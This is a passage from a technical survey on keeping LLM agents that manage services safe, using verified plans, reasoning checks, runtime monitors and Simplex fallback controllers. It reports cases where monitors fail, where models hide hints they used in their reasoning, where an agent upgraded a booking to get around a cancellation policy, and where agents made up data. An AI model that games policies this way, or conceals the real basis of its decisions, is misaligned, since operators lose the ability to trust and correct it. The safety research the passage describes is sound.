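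Choosing good conditions is harder than enforcing them. ARBITER's rule-based planner treats a release as the cause only if it went out within the last 240 seconds. In the earlier example, the release went out at 13:50, 13 minutes before the alert at 14:03, so this condition would have ruled out the most likely remedy.

A contract covers one call at a time. Other requirements concern the trace, which is the list of all calls so far with their arguments and results. An airline might require its booking agent to check that a customer has not flown any part of a booking before cancelling it. As a formula, this is:

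∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

Every call that cancels a booking must come after a call that checked the same booking and returned true. If the bookings did not have to match, a check on one customer's booking would permit the cancellation of another's. Requirements can also restrict where data comes from. For example, requiring a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the booking prevents the LLM from inventing it.

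### How Soteria verifies a plan

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched the research literature in May 2026 and found no system that gave a formal safety guarantee for an agent's whole plan. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) have since described one that does, under certain assumptions. An LLM writes a plan, and a verifier checks it before any tool runs. If a check fails, the LLM receives the reason and can try again, up to eight times. An LLM then carries out the plan.

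A Soteria plan is a guarded transition system, a set of states with transitions between them. Each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the plan can take it. Plans can branch but cannot return to an earlier state, so the number of paths is finite. For programs with unrestricted loops, no algorithm can settle questions about their behaviour in every case.

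In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks to cancel a booking, and the LLM proposes this plan:

1. LOOKUP: retrieve the booking.
2. CHECK_AGE: calculate how many hours ago the customer made it.
3. CHECK_RULES: if the answer is at most 24, go to DO_CANCEL. Otherwise, end without cancelling.
4. DO_CANCEL: cancel the booking and end.

The verifier works out what must be true on arrival at each state. If Σ(s) describes what holds at state s, and the plan moves from there to s′ through a transition with guard g and a tool call with postcondition Q, then

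Σ(s′) = Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q

When several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their descriptions with "or", because execution may have reached the state through any of them. The postconditions of the lookup and the time calculation both hold when execution reaches CHECK_RULES. They still hold when it reaches DO_CANCEL, and the booking is also at most 24 hours old.

Soteria uses these descriptions in three checks:

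- Contracts: before every tool call, Σ(s) ∧ g must imply the tool's precondition.
- Progress: some possible data must lead to each state, and at least one guard must be true wherever the plan branches. The guards "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every case. With "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would get stuck on a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.
- Policy compliance: every path through the plan must satisfy all requirements on the trace.

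For the policy check, the verifier adds bookkeeping that exists only in the proof. It numbers the steps, keeps a log of calls to each tool a requirement mentions, and records which results each variable came from. "Before" then means "has a lower step number", and each requirement becomes a statement about the logs at the end of the plan.

Soteria passes all these statements to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny uses an automatic solver to search for values that would make a statement false. If the solver proves that none exist, the statement holds for every booking, date and tool result that the contracts allow. The solver may not reach an answer within its limit of ten seconds per state.

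The cancellation plan fails the policy check. On the path that cancels the booking, the cancellation log has one entry but the log of No-Flown checks is empty, so no earlier check matches the cancellation. Dafny reports the error, and Soteria sends the failed requirement to the LLM. A corrected plan runs the No-Flown check after the lookup and cancels only if the result is true.

He and colleagues turned standard procedures such as cancellation into sub-plans to keep plans short. Soteria verifies each sub-plan separately, and a larger plan can then call it like a tool. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 when the LLM had to write each plan in one piece. The proof of the larger plan uses only the sub-plans' contracts, so it covers a requirement that links calls in two different sub-plans only as far as those contracts specify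 it.

### The same check for undoing a release

Undoing a release can leave the service unable to read recent data, as in the earlier double-undo example. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, changes in how programs store or exchange data are the most common reason engineers cannot undo a release. AWS engineers therefore split such a change into two releases. The first lets all servers read the new format, and the second makes them start writing it. Engineers can safely undo the second release, but not both, because the original version cannot read data in the new format.

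Suppose release 57 of the web service enabled it to read compressed orders, and release 58 started writing them. Undoing 58 is safe, but undoing 57 as well makes recent orders unreadable. The operator could prevent this with a tool called Can-Undo, which reports whether the previous version can read all current data, and the following requirement:

∀c: Undo. ∃c′: Can-Undo. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.release = c.release ∧ c′.result = true

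The contract for Current-Release guarantees a release number r of at least 1. Undo has the precondition r ≥ 2, because nothing came before the first release. The LLM proposes this plan:

| State | Action | What holds on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | r = Current-Release() | nothing yet |
| CHECK_AGE | m = Minutes-Since(r) | r ≥ 1 |
| DECIDE | if m ≤ 30, go to UNDO; otherwise, ask a person | r ≥ 1, m ≥ 0 |
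| UNDO | Undo(r), then end | r ≥ 1, 0 ≤ m ≤ 30 |

The plan cannot get stuck, but it fails the other two checks. Since r ≥ 1 does not imply r ≥ 2, the plan might try to undo the first release. The log of Can-Undo calls is also empty. The LLM can fix both faults by adding "ok = Can-Undo(r)" before DECIDE and changing the condition there to "m ≤ 30, r ≥ 2 and ok is true". The plan then passes all three checks, whatever the release number and the time.

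If another alert arrives at 14:04 and the manager proposes undoing release 57, the earlier check of release 58 does not apply because the release numbers differ. A new call to Can-Undo would return false, and the manager would send the question to a person.

A self-managing system would need a new plan for each alert, and each proof starts with empty logs. A limit such as "at most two undos per hour" therefore needs a runtime monitor that keeps a record of earlier plans. The proof also doesn't show that the result of Can-Undo is still correct when the undo starts. For that, the operator needs a conditional command like those Zheng and colleagues tested.

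Like Soteria, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) checks whole plans. It converts a plan into a finite set of states and labels them with the tool calls, the origin of the data and whether the data is trustworthy. A model checker then tests the plan against temporal requirements. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that leads to it, which the LLM can use to repair the plan. The trustworthiness labels would suit a manager that reads logs, since a requirement could forbid the use of log text in commands.

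### What the proof and the blocking each contributed

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service and 43 involving files and documents. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, they ran each model without protection, with an LLM that judged every call, and with two existing runtime monitors.

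Conformance, the paper's term for the share of tasks without a requirement violation, was 100% with Soteria for every model and benchmark, and at most 93% with any alternative. Soteria's success rate, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative for the same model and benchmark.

The perfect conformance is less surprising than it looks, because Soteria also has a runtime monitor. It blocks calls according to the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. An experiment that added the components one at a time on the airline tasks shows how much of the result came from the monitor:

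| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Runtime blocking added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model. The LLM that carries out the plan receives it as a flowchart of the remaining steps but may make other calls. If the retries run out, Soteria goes ahead with a partly verified plan. He and colleagues also describe a strict mode, in which ordinary code permits only the calls that a fully verified plan allows in its current state. The proof then also applies to the execution, but they report no benchmark results for this mode. Strict mode also blocks harmless calls, such as looking up a second booking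 that the customer mentions.

Plans help enforce requirements that blocking individual calls cannot. One of the file requirements is that the agent must read every file back after writing it. No single call violates this, but a verifier can reject a plan that leaves out the read. A plan also gives the agent another course of action when a call is blocked. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet the agents usually finished fewer than one task in 20 safely and correctly because they turned to other unsafe actions.

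The largest improvement came in retail, where Opus 4.6 succeeded in 90.4% of tasks with Soteria and completed 53.5% without protection, even counting tasks with violations. In one failure, the unprotected model made 11 lookups about an order and then transferred the customer to a person instead of exchanging the item. It completed the task with a plan that named the exchange as the next step.

In other tests, Soteria's benefit was smaller or came with fewer completed tasks. On the file tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% with Soteria. Without protection it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation. In the main airline test, which ran once, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 60% of tasks with Soteria and 50% with the best alternative, a monitor called AgentSpec. Over five further runs, in which Soteria had three planning retries instead of eight, success averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0%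 with AgentSpec. Conformance with Soteria was still 100% in every run, compared with an average of 91.2% for AgentSpec.

Soteria's planning would be fast enough for a manager that receives one alert a minute. On the airline tasks, the median planning time per conversation turn was below three seconds for every model, and planning took less than eight seconds in 99% of turns. The cost per task was 1.7 to 6.7 times that of the unprotected model, mainly because Soteria makes a new plan at each turn.

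People also had to validate the requirements. An LLM drafted them from the policy documents, and He and colleagues checked them clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas in total. While auditing the results, they corrected formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones. The 100% therefore applies to the corrected formulas, and an operator who relies on an LLM's first draft should expect a weaker result.

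### What "verified tool use" covers

A verified plan calls its tools with valid arguments and in a permitted order, but it may still have the wrong goal. If a surge in traffic caused the slow responses, the corrected plan to undo release 58 would pass every check but would not help. A permitted sequence can also defeat the purpose of a requirement. In one airline task, an unprotected agent upgraded a booking to business class, apparently because the airline lets customers cancel business bookings, and then cancelled it. Although He and colleagues call this an unintended workaround, none of their 24 airline formulas forbids the upgrade, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and made the required checks could satisfy all of them.

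The proof also assumes that the tools do what their contracts specify. AWS tests whether a release is reversible by installing it on about half the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then rolling it back. One change passed all tests but still caused errors for customers. Each service in the test environment had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side. If Can-Undo relied on such a test, it could return true for a release that engineers cannot safely undo, and a verified plan would undo it.

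Soteria checks each result against the tool's postcondition and stops if the result violates it. This catches a cancellation tool that returns a booking still marked as active, but not a wrong answer from Can-Undo if the postcondition requires only that the answer be true or false. A stronger postcondition would need another way to check whether the old version can read the data.

### Checking the written reasoning

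A valid plan can be unwise, so engineers would also like to check the reasons for it. Most current LLMs write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into logic and tests whether it follows from what came before.

An LLM translates the statements, and Z3, the solver that Dafny also uses, tests each new one against the earlier ones. If the earlier statements imply the opposite of the new one, the step fails as a contradiction. If they imply the new statement, it passes. Otherwise, the LLM looks for additional premises in the source documents or in common knowledge, and the solver tests whether these are consistent with the earlier statements and, together with them, imply the new one. If the premises fail either test, the step fails as ungrounded.

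In the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. The reasoning includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". That step doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so the LLM supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The solver can then derive the step, because 2023 − 2005 = 18. According to the source document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so Charlie does. If the step had been "Charlie is at most 15 years old in 2023", the answer would still have been right, but the solver could not have derived the step.

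Feng and colleagues tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing was a good sign that an answer was correct in the logic puzzles, but it made little difference in biomedicine. Most arguments failed, including many that led to correct answers. At pass rates like these, a manager that asked a person whenever its argument failed would ask about 790 to 1,220 questions a day. Letting the LLM revise failed arguments raised the pass rates, but only to about 60% for the puzzles and 25% for tax law.

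Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the solver proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. The translation or a premise may still be wrong. Suppose the web service's manager concludes that release 58 caused slow responses because they began after it went out at 13:50. The argument becomes valid if the LLM adds the premise that whatever changed shortly before a slowdown caused it. That premise is often false, but the solver cannot detect this. VeriCoT can use another LLM to judge the premises, but that judgement is not a proof.

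*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang et al., 2026) checks each step while the LLM is still reasoning and, when a step fails, makes it try again from the last valid one. This often improved the answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on one set of logic puzzles rose from 54% to 80%. But with Gemini 2.5 on another set, accuracy fell slightly, from 79% to 78%, even though the share of steps that failed the check fell from 76% to 28%.

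### Whether the reasoning produced the decision

Even a valid argument with true premises may not be the reason for a model's decision. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding a hint about the answer to exam-style questions and checking whether models that used the hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the web service, an old log entry such as "undoing the release fixed this last time" could act as a similar hint. The manager might then write a sound analysis of processor load and error counts that had no influence on its choice.

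Written steps can also be wrong without affecting the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written step and still reach the right answer without mentioning a correction, so some other computation must have produced the answer.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took correct solutions by a model, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma 2, a small open model, the altered step led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, but in 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The written steps had more effect on the harder problems, so a false statement inserted into the reasoning is more likely to cause a wrong decision there.

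Editing a model's written reasoning can overstate its influence, because the model may be reacting to the inconsistency the edit introduced. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, intervened inside the model instead. They gave it chains of lookups among invented words and, at the point where it had written an intermediate result, replaced its internal values with those from a run in which that result was different. If the model was using the written step, its final answer should change to match.

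In a model with 4 billion parameters, this happened in 76.9% of cases, compared with 88.2% when they edited the text. In a smaller model, it happened in 54.8% of cases, and the rate fell from 68% for chains of two lookups to 30% for chains of six. The link between reasoning and answer was weaker on harder problems, whereas Jia and Mu found the opposite. Both studies used small models, and the tasks were very different, so neither result predicts how a current LLM would behave as a manager. Operators could run such tests on their own alerts, but replacing internal values requires access to the model's weights, which customers of hosted models don't have.

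Passing a reasoning check does not guarantee anything about the action, because nothing forces the LLM to act on the argument it has written. A failed check can still be a good reason to involve a person. In Soteria's strict mode, by contrast, ordinary code blocks every call that the plan does not permit, so the proof applies to the manager's actions even if the LLM chose the plan for reasons it never wrote down.

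## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor is a program outside the LLM that checks each call when the manager proposes it. In Soteria's strict mode, the code that blocks calls compares them with a verified plan, but a monitor can also work without a plan, which suits an agent that chooses each step only after seeing the result of the last one. A monitor that only blocks calls cannot act itself, so a service also needs a controller that can act when the LLM fails to.

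### The monitor cycle

For each proposed call, a monitor goes through four steps:

1. Intercept: it holds the call before the managed system receives it.
2. Project: it works out what the log of calls, or the state of the system, would be if the call went ahead.
3. Evaluate: it checks the requirement against this projection.
4. Commit or block: it passes the call on and records it, or rejects it and returns the reason to the manager.

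Suppose the web service has the rule "at most two undos in any hour", and the log contains undos at 13:20 and 13:58. At 14:03, the manager proposes to undo release 58. The monitor adds this call to a copy of the log, counts three undos since 13:03 and blocks it. The same proposal would pass at 14:21, when the first undo is more than an hour old. The monitor must finish one cycle before starting the next. Otherwise, if two agents each proposed an undo at the same moment, both undos could pass because each would be counted as the second of the hour.

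The projection is exact if the requirement concerns only the number or order of calls, because the monitor has access to the next call before adding it. If the requirement concerns the system's state, the monitor must predict the call's effect. To enforce "at least four copies are answering requests", it needs a model in which a restart makes one copy temporarily unavailable. Samani and Atkeson point out that such a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict. If restarting one copy also empties a cache that all copies share, a monitor that only counts copies will still allow the restart.

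### What blocking can enforce

Blocking works for safety properties because the monitor can reject the call that would cause the violation. The empty log satisfies the property, and the monitor adds a call only if the longer log still satisfies it. The log therefore never violates the property, whatever the LLM proposes.

Like other limits on actions, this one applies only to the manager's own calls. "Response time never exceeds two seconds" is also a safety property, but a surge of visitors can violate it without the manager making any call that could be blocked.

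The monitor can't enforce "the fault is eventually repaired" for a different reason. No finite log can violate a requirement like this, so the monitor never has grounds to reject a call. Even if it rejected every call, the fault would remain forever without any finite log proving a violation. The monitor can block calls that the LLM proposes, but it can't add a repair that the LLM never attempts.

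A monitor can raise an alarm when a deadline passes, but by then it is too late to start a repair. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) notes that real-time systems routinely use watchdogs, programs that detect when another program is busy without making progress. A watchdog could detect that a manager keeps rereading the same log, but another component would still have to repair the service.

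A monitor can also prevent an agent from ending a task while a duty is outstanding. Soteria, by He and colleagues, checks for such duties when the agent finishes. A self-managing system never finishes, so its engineers would have to define an end point, for example by treating each alert as a separate task.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for writing monitors. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (a list of conditions) and an enforcement (what happens if all the conditions are true). In their example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A similar rule for the web service could be:

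```
rule @inspect_undo
trigger undo_release
check !previous_version_can_read_data
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before every undo, AgentSpec would run a function that tests whether the previous version can read the current data. If the previous version can't, AgentSpec would ask a person to decide. An AgentSpec rule can also stop the task, carry out a predefined action or make the LLM reconsider. Reconsidering gives the weakest assurance, because the LLM chooses the replacement action.

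Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. In two categories, the programs did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Of the other 364 programs, the rules flagged 333, or 91%. Most of the 31 they missed came from one category, programs that leak secrets indirectly. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless.

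The rules reduced the share of hazardous instructions that a household robot agent carried out from up to 79%, depending on the category, to zero. The agent's success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, which is negligible for a manager that takes seconds to decide.

The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the results apply to hazards that somebody has already described. A rule's wording affects how well it covers new cases. One rule stops the robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, so it also protects objects that the rule's author never thought of. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote a rule for the same purpose that banned all pouring, even to water a plant. The rules o1 wrote for programs caught 87% of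 the risky programs, but some named only the sensitive files given as examples and missed similar files.

### Agent-C

AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary functions, and the guarantee depends on whether their authors programmed them correctly. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, in which rules about the order of calls have an exact meaning in logic. The requirement to test a release before undoing it would look like this:

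Before(Undo(release = r), True, Can-Undo(release = s), s = r and output = true)

"True" means that the rule applies to every undo, whatever the release. Agent-C translates the rule into the same kind of formula that Soteria uses. Rules can also concern later calls:

After(Pause(copy = c), True, Resume(copy = d), d = c)

Every copy that the manager pauses must resume at some later time. As a formula, where t and t′ are positions in the log:

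∀t. tool(t) = Pause ⇒ ∃t′ > t. tool(t′) = Resume ∧ copy(t′) = copy(t)

To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the log and uses the solver Z3 to find out whether any continuation of the log could satisfy all the rules. Agent-C rejects an undo without an earlier test, because no later call can add the missing earlier test. It allows the manager to pause a copy, because the manager could still resume it. When the LLM tries to finish, Agent-C adds a marker after which no further calls may follow. If a copy is still paused, no continuation can satisfy the rules, and the session ends in an error state.

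Kamath and colleagues prove that a log that satisfies the rules still does so after Agent-C adds a call, and that every session that ends normally has satisfied all the rules. The guarantee is limited for "After" rules because a session can still end in error, and the copy then stays paused until a person or another program resumes it. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the data the rules refer to. This assumption is often false in a live service, as with the concurrent changes that Zheng and colleagues tested.

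#### Generating a permitted call

After rejecting a call, Agent-C makes the LLM generate another. With an open model, it does this inside the decoder. The LLM generates the name of a tool and then the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text instead of a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument and has the LLM generate it again. If the complete call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes it back to the tool's name and makes the same violation less likely on the next attempt.

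Agent-C needs token probabilities to delete only part of an answer. Providers of hosted models don't reveal them, so with these models Agent-C discards the whole answer and prompts the model again. Both methods enforce the same rules, but deleting only part of an answer is more efficient. With Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on 42.1% of retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for prompting again, and used 40% fewer output tokens. If Agent-C runs out of attempts, it records an error and does not execute the forbidden call.

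Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which an LLM plays the customer. In the table, success means the agent completed the task without a violation. The researchers did not test AgentSpec with the two commercial models, which newer models have since replaced.

| Model and tasks | No violation, unprotected | Success, unprotected | Success, AgentSpec | Success, Agent-C |
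|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | – | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | – | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | – | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | – | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, no agent violated a rule in any task, as the proof implies. The success rate also rose for every model, though only by two to five percentage points for the commercial ones. The benefit was larger when customers tried to obtain something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. In 17 such retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did what the attacker wanted five times without Agent-C and never with it. The checks lengthened the average ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B.

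### Simplex: a fallback that takes over in time

Neither AgentSpec nor Agent-C helps if the manager should add copies but doesn't. Aircraft and spacecraft engineers have a design for this, called Simplex, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. A capable but unverified controller runs the system. When the system comes close to the limits of safe operation, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback can be less capable than the main controller, because it only has to keep the system safe.

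The guarantee comes from the switch and the fallback, so engineers don't need to understand the main controller. *ADMITBench* (2026) mentions a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose internals are unavailable, such as hosted LLMs. In principle, an operator could replace the LLM without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this holds only under certain conditions, and that a common way of certifying such systems violates them.

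#### When to switch

The switch must act before the requirement fails, because the fallback needs time to take effect. A state is recoverable if the fallback could take over immediately and keep the requirement satisfied from then on. The switch should allow an LLM action only if the requirement will hold until the next check and the state will still be recoverable at that check, whatever the surroundings do within assumed limits. Otherwise, the fallback takes over at once.

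If the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it in one. When the switch allows the LLM's action, it has checked that the next state is recoverable. When it rejects the action, the fallback takes over and, by the definition of a recoverable state, can keep the requirement satisfied from then on. The proof holds whatever the LLM proposes.

Suppose the web service's fallback is a rule-based scaler, and the requirement is that the running copies can handle the traffic. The switch checks once a minute, and a new copy takes one minute to start. Engineers assume that traffic grows by at most one copy's worth per minute and never exceeds what 20 copies can handle.

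A state is then recoverable if the service has at least one spare copy, because traffic can grow by up to one copy's capacity while the scaler's new copies are starting. To guarantee a spare copy at the next check, the service needs two more copies than current traffic requires, counting any that will have started by then. In general, the spare capacity must be at least g × (T + L), where g is the fastest rate at which traffic can grow, T is the time between checks and L is the time the fallback needs to take effect.

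In the earlier example, six copies are running, traffic needs five, and at 14:03 the manager proposes reducing them to four. The service needs seven, so the switch rejects the proposal and the scaler starts another copy. By 14:04, traffic may need six copies, but seven are running. If the switch had allowed the reduction and waited until the service was overloaded to intervene, customers would have had slow or failed requests for at least a minute while new copies started.

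Because six copies are not enough, the switch would also have taken over if the manager had proposed no change or had not answered in time. Blocking alone could not have done this. Once the scaler is in control, the switch must stop late commands from the LLM so they do not undo the scaler's work.

The guarantee holds only if the system stays within the assumed limits, and more cautious limits require more spare capacity. If traffic could grow by three copies' worth per minute, the service would need six spare copies instead of two. Engineers can reduce this margin by calculating during operation which states the system could reach before the next check. They can also estimate how likely a violation is, as the monitor ProbGuard does, instead of assuming the worst case.

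Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the LLM. If the LLM gets control back as soon as there are two spare copies, it may immediately propose removing one, and control could switch back and forth every minute. A waiting period or a larger margin for returning control prevents this.

#### Software without a safe resting state

The underwater vehicle in ENTRUST can stop when its manager finds no acceptable configuration. Switching off a web service, by contrast, makes it useless to customers, and leaving it alone is safe only for a while, because visitors keep arriving, disks fill up and security certificates expire. The fallback therefore has to keep the service running, possibly for hours, until an engineer arrives.

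It can make this easier by moving the service to a reduced mode. The web shop could leave out optional content, as the SWIM simulator does with its dimmer, or let customers browse but not order. This mode is the closest thing to a resting state, but the engineers must build and test it in advance.

The scaler is also a fallback for only one requirement. If release 58 is faulty, the scaler starts more copies of it, and the service has enough copies but still doesn't work. Engineers could add a rule that undoes the latest release if the test for reversibility succeeds. But the fallback is trustworthy because it is simple, and each added rule makes it harder to verify.

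Software can also go from a safe state to an unrecoverable one in a single step, as when one command deletes a database, so the switch has to evaluate each command before it runs. An aircraft usually approaches its limits gradually, which gives a switch time to react. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) similarly distinguishes shields for continuous or reactive controllers from checks on an agent's individual changes to a cloud system. Its method has several evaluators judge whether a change makes sense, so its assurance is probabilistic.

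The fallback may have to take over partway through a change that has several steps. If the LLM has converted half of a database to a new format, the old and new versions of the service may both be unable to use it. The switch should let the LLM start such a conversion only if the fallback can complete or reverse it from every intermediate step.

### The verifier tax

Even a monitor that stops most forbidden calls may leave the user without a useful result. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax*, using τ-bench and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared an unprotected agent with two designs in which the model planned, proposed a call and then checked the proposal itself, using a different prompt. In one design, the verifier's prompt also contained the policy rules. The agent could revise a rejected call, but after three rejections the system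 carried out the last proposal anyway.

Dantas and colleagues cite this study for the figure of 94%, which is its best interception rate. The verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. The table shows that in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation.

| Model and tasks | Completed, unprotected | Completed without a violation, unprotected | Completed, verifier with rules | Completed without a violation, verifier with rules |
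|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues summarise this as enforcement reducing the rate of safe success, but the figures do not support that. The rate was already close to zero without a verifier and never fell when the researchers added one with the rules. The verifiers did clearly increase the agents' token use, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. Dantas and colleagues rate the finding's certainty at their lowest level because it comes from a single unreplicated study.

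In most violations, the agent had made up information instead of obtaining it properly. After a rejection, the agents seldom found a permitted way to continue, and in nearly 85% of interventions they looped or stalled. The rule that accepted the last proposal had little effect because it applied in only 28 runs. More time would not have helped much either, since in a separate test on retail tasks, agents succeeded no more often with a limit of 80 conversation turns than with a limit of 30.

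The 94.1% figure should be read with caution, because an audit of the logs found made-up information in 93.7% of the same model's retail runs, most of which had a verifier. The verifier therefore probably did not detect many of the violations the audit counted.

He and colleagues obtained a very different result with Soteria. Their four models completed 60% to 88% of airline tasks from a newer version of the benchmark without any violations, compared with 30% to 56% for the best alternative. Part of the difference is due to the models, which completed 28% to 52% of these tasks without a violation even when they had no protection.

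Model size cannot be the whole explanation, however. Qwen3-8B is smaller than either model that Sah and colleagues used, yet it succeeded in 42.1% of retail tasks with Agent-C. One likely reason is that Agent-C and Soteria check calls with logical formulas, whereas Sah and colleagues relied on the same small LLM that had proposed the call to judge it. After blocking a call, Soteria also shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan, and Agent-C makes the model generate another call.

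The experiments also differed in how they simulated the customer and what they counted as a violation. Sah and colleagues used a small model to play the customer, whereas Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a customer who answers badly can make a task much harder. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. An operator should at least measure how many faults the manager repairs without a violation, since the number of blocked calls can look good even when few repairs succeed.

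### Relying more or less on the LLM

Switching to a fallback is a drastic way to rely less on an LLM. Samani and Atkeson describe six dimensions along which a system can adjust its reliance as evidence about the LLM accumulates. The last column gives examples for the web service.

| Dimension | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Whether the LLM or another source decides | The scaler handles traffic surges and the LLM handles faulty releases |
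| Influence | How much weight the LLM's answer gets | The manager averages the LLM's estimate of traffic with a statistical forecast |
| Invocation | When to ask the LLM | Only if the scaler has not reduced latency within five minutes |
| Oversight | Whether to check the LLM's answer before using it | A person reviews every undo, or only one in 20 |
| Persistence | Whether an earlier answer stays in use | The manager abandons a repair plan if latency rises after the first step |
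| Latitude | Which options the LLM may choose from | At first the LLM may only add copies, and later it may also undo releases |

Each adjustment requires another component that can take over some of the LLM's work. For example, an operator can't reassign traffic surges without a scaler to handle them, or reduce the LLM's influence without a second forecast to use.

The system must also estimate the LLM's reliability from the LLM's original proposals. Samani and Atkeson illustrate this with the 2023 GPT-4 blocks experiment described earlier, which is now of historical interest. Of GPT-4's first 100 plans, 40 were valid. After an ordinary program checked them and GPT-4 revised the rejected ones, 88 were valid. The 88% figure describes the LLM and the checker together, so using it to decide whether the checker is still needed would be a mistake.

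#### From an estimate to a decision

For oversight, the decision is a comparison of costs. Suppose the LLM decides wrongly with probability p. A check catches a share a of the wrong decisions and mistakenly rejects a share f of the right ones. If a wrong action costs L, a mistaken rejection costs W and the check itself costs c, then checking is worthwhile when

p × a × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

In the 2023 experiment, using GPT-4 to check 100 plans would have stopped seven invalid plans and one valid one. The checks would have been worthwhile only if 7L > 100c + W, where L is the loss from running an invalid plan, c is the cost of one check, and W is the loss from blocking a valid plan. In the web service, a needless restart does little harm, so occasional checks may be enough. Rolling back the wrong release can make orders unreadable, which justifies a check even if the LLM rarely makes that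 mistake.

Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample of the LLM's decisions, because a system that stops checking can't detect when the LLM gets worse. A person who reviews one decision in 20 would review 72 a day. If the error rate rises to 2%, there is a 77% chance that the first day's reviews include at least one wrong decision.

If the LLM may change without notice, older results should count for less. A discounted bandit learns which of several sources works best, and multiplies the weight of every earlier result by a constant, such as 0.99, each time a new one arrives. With 0.99, the total weight never exceeds 100, so the method in effect uses about 100 decisions. It reacts quickly to a change, but 100 faultless decisions can only support the claim that the error rate is below about 3%.

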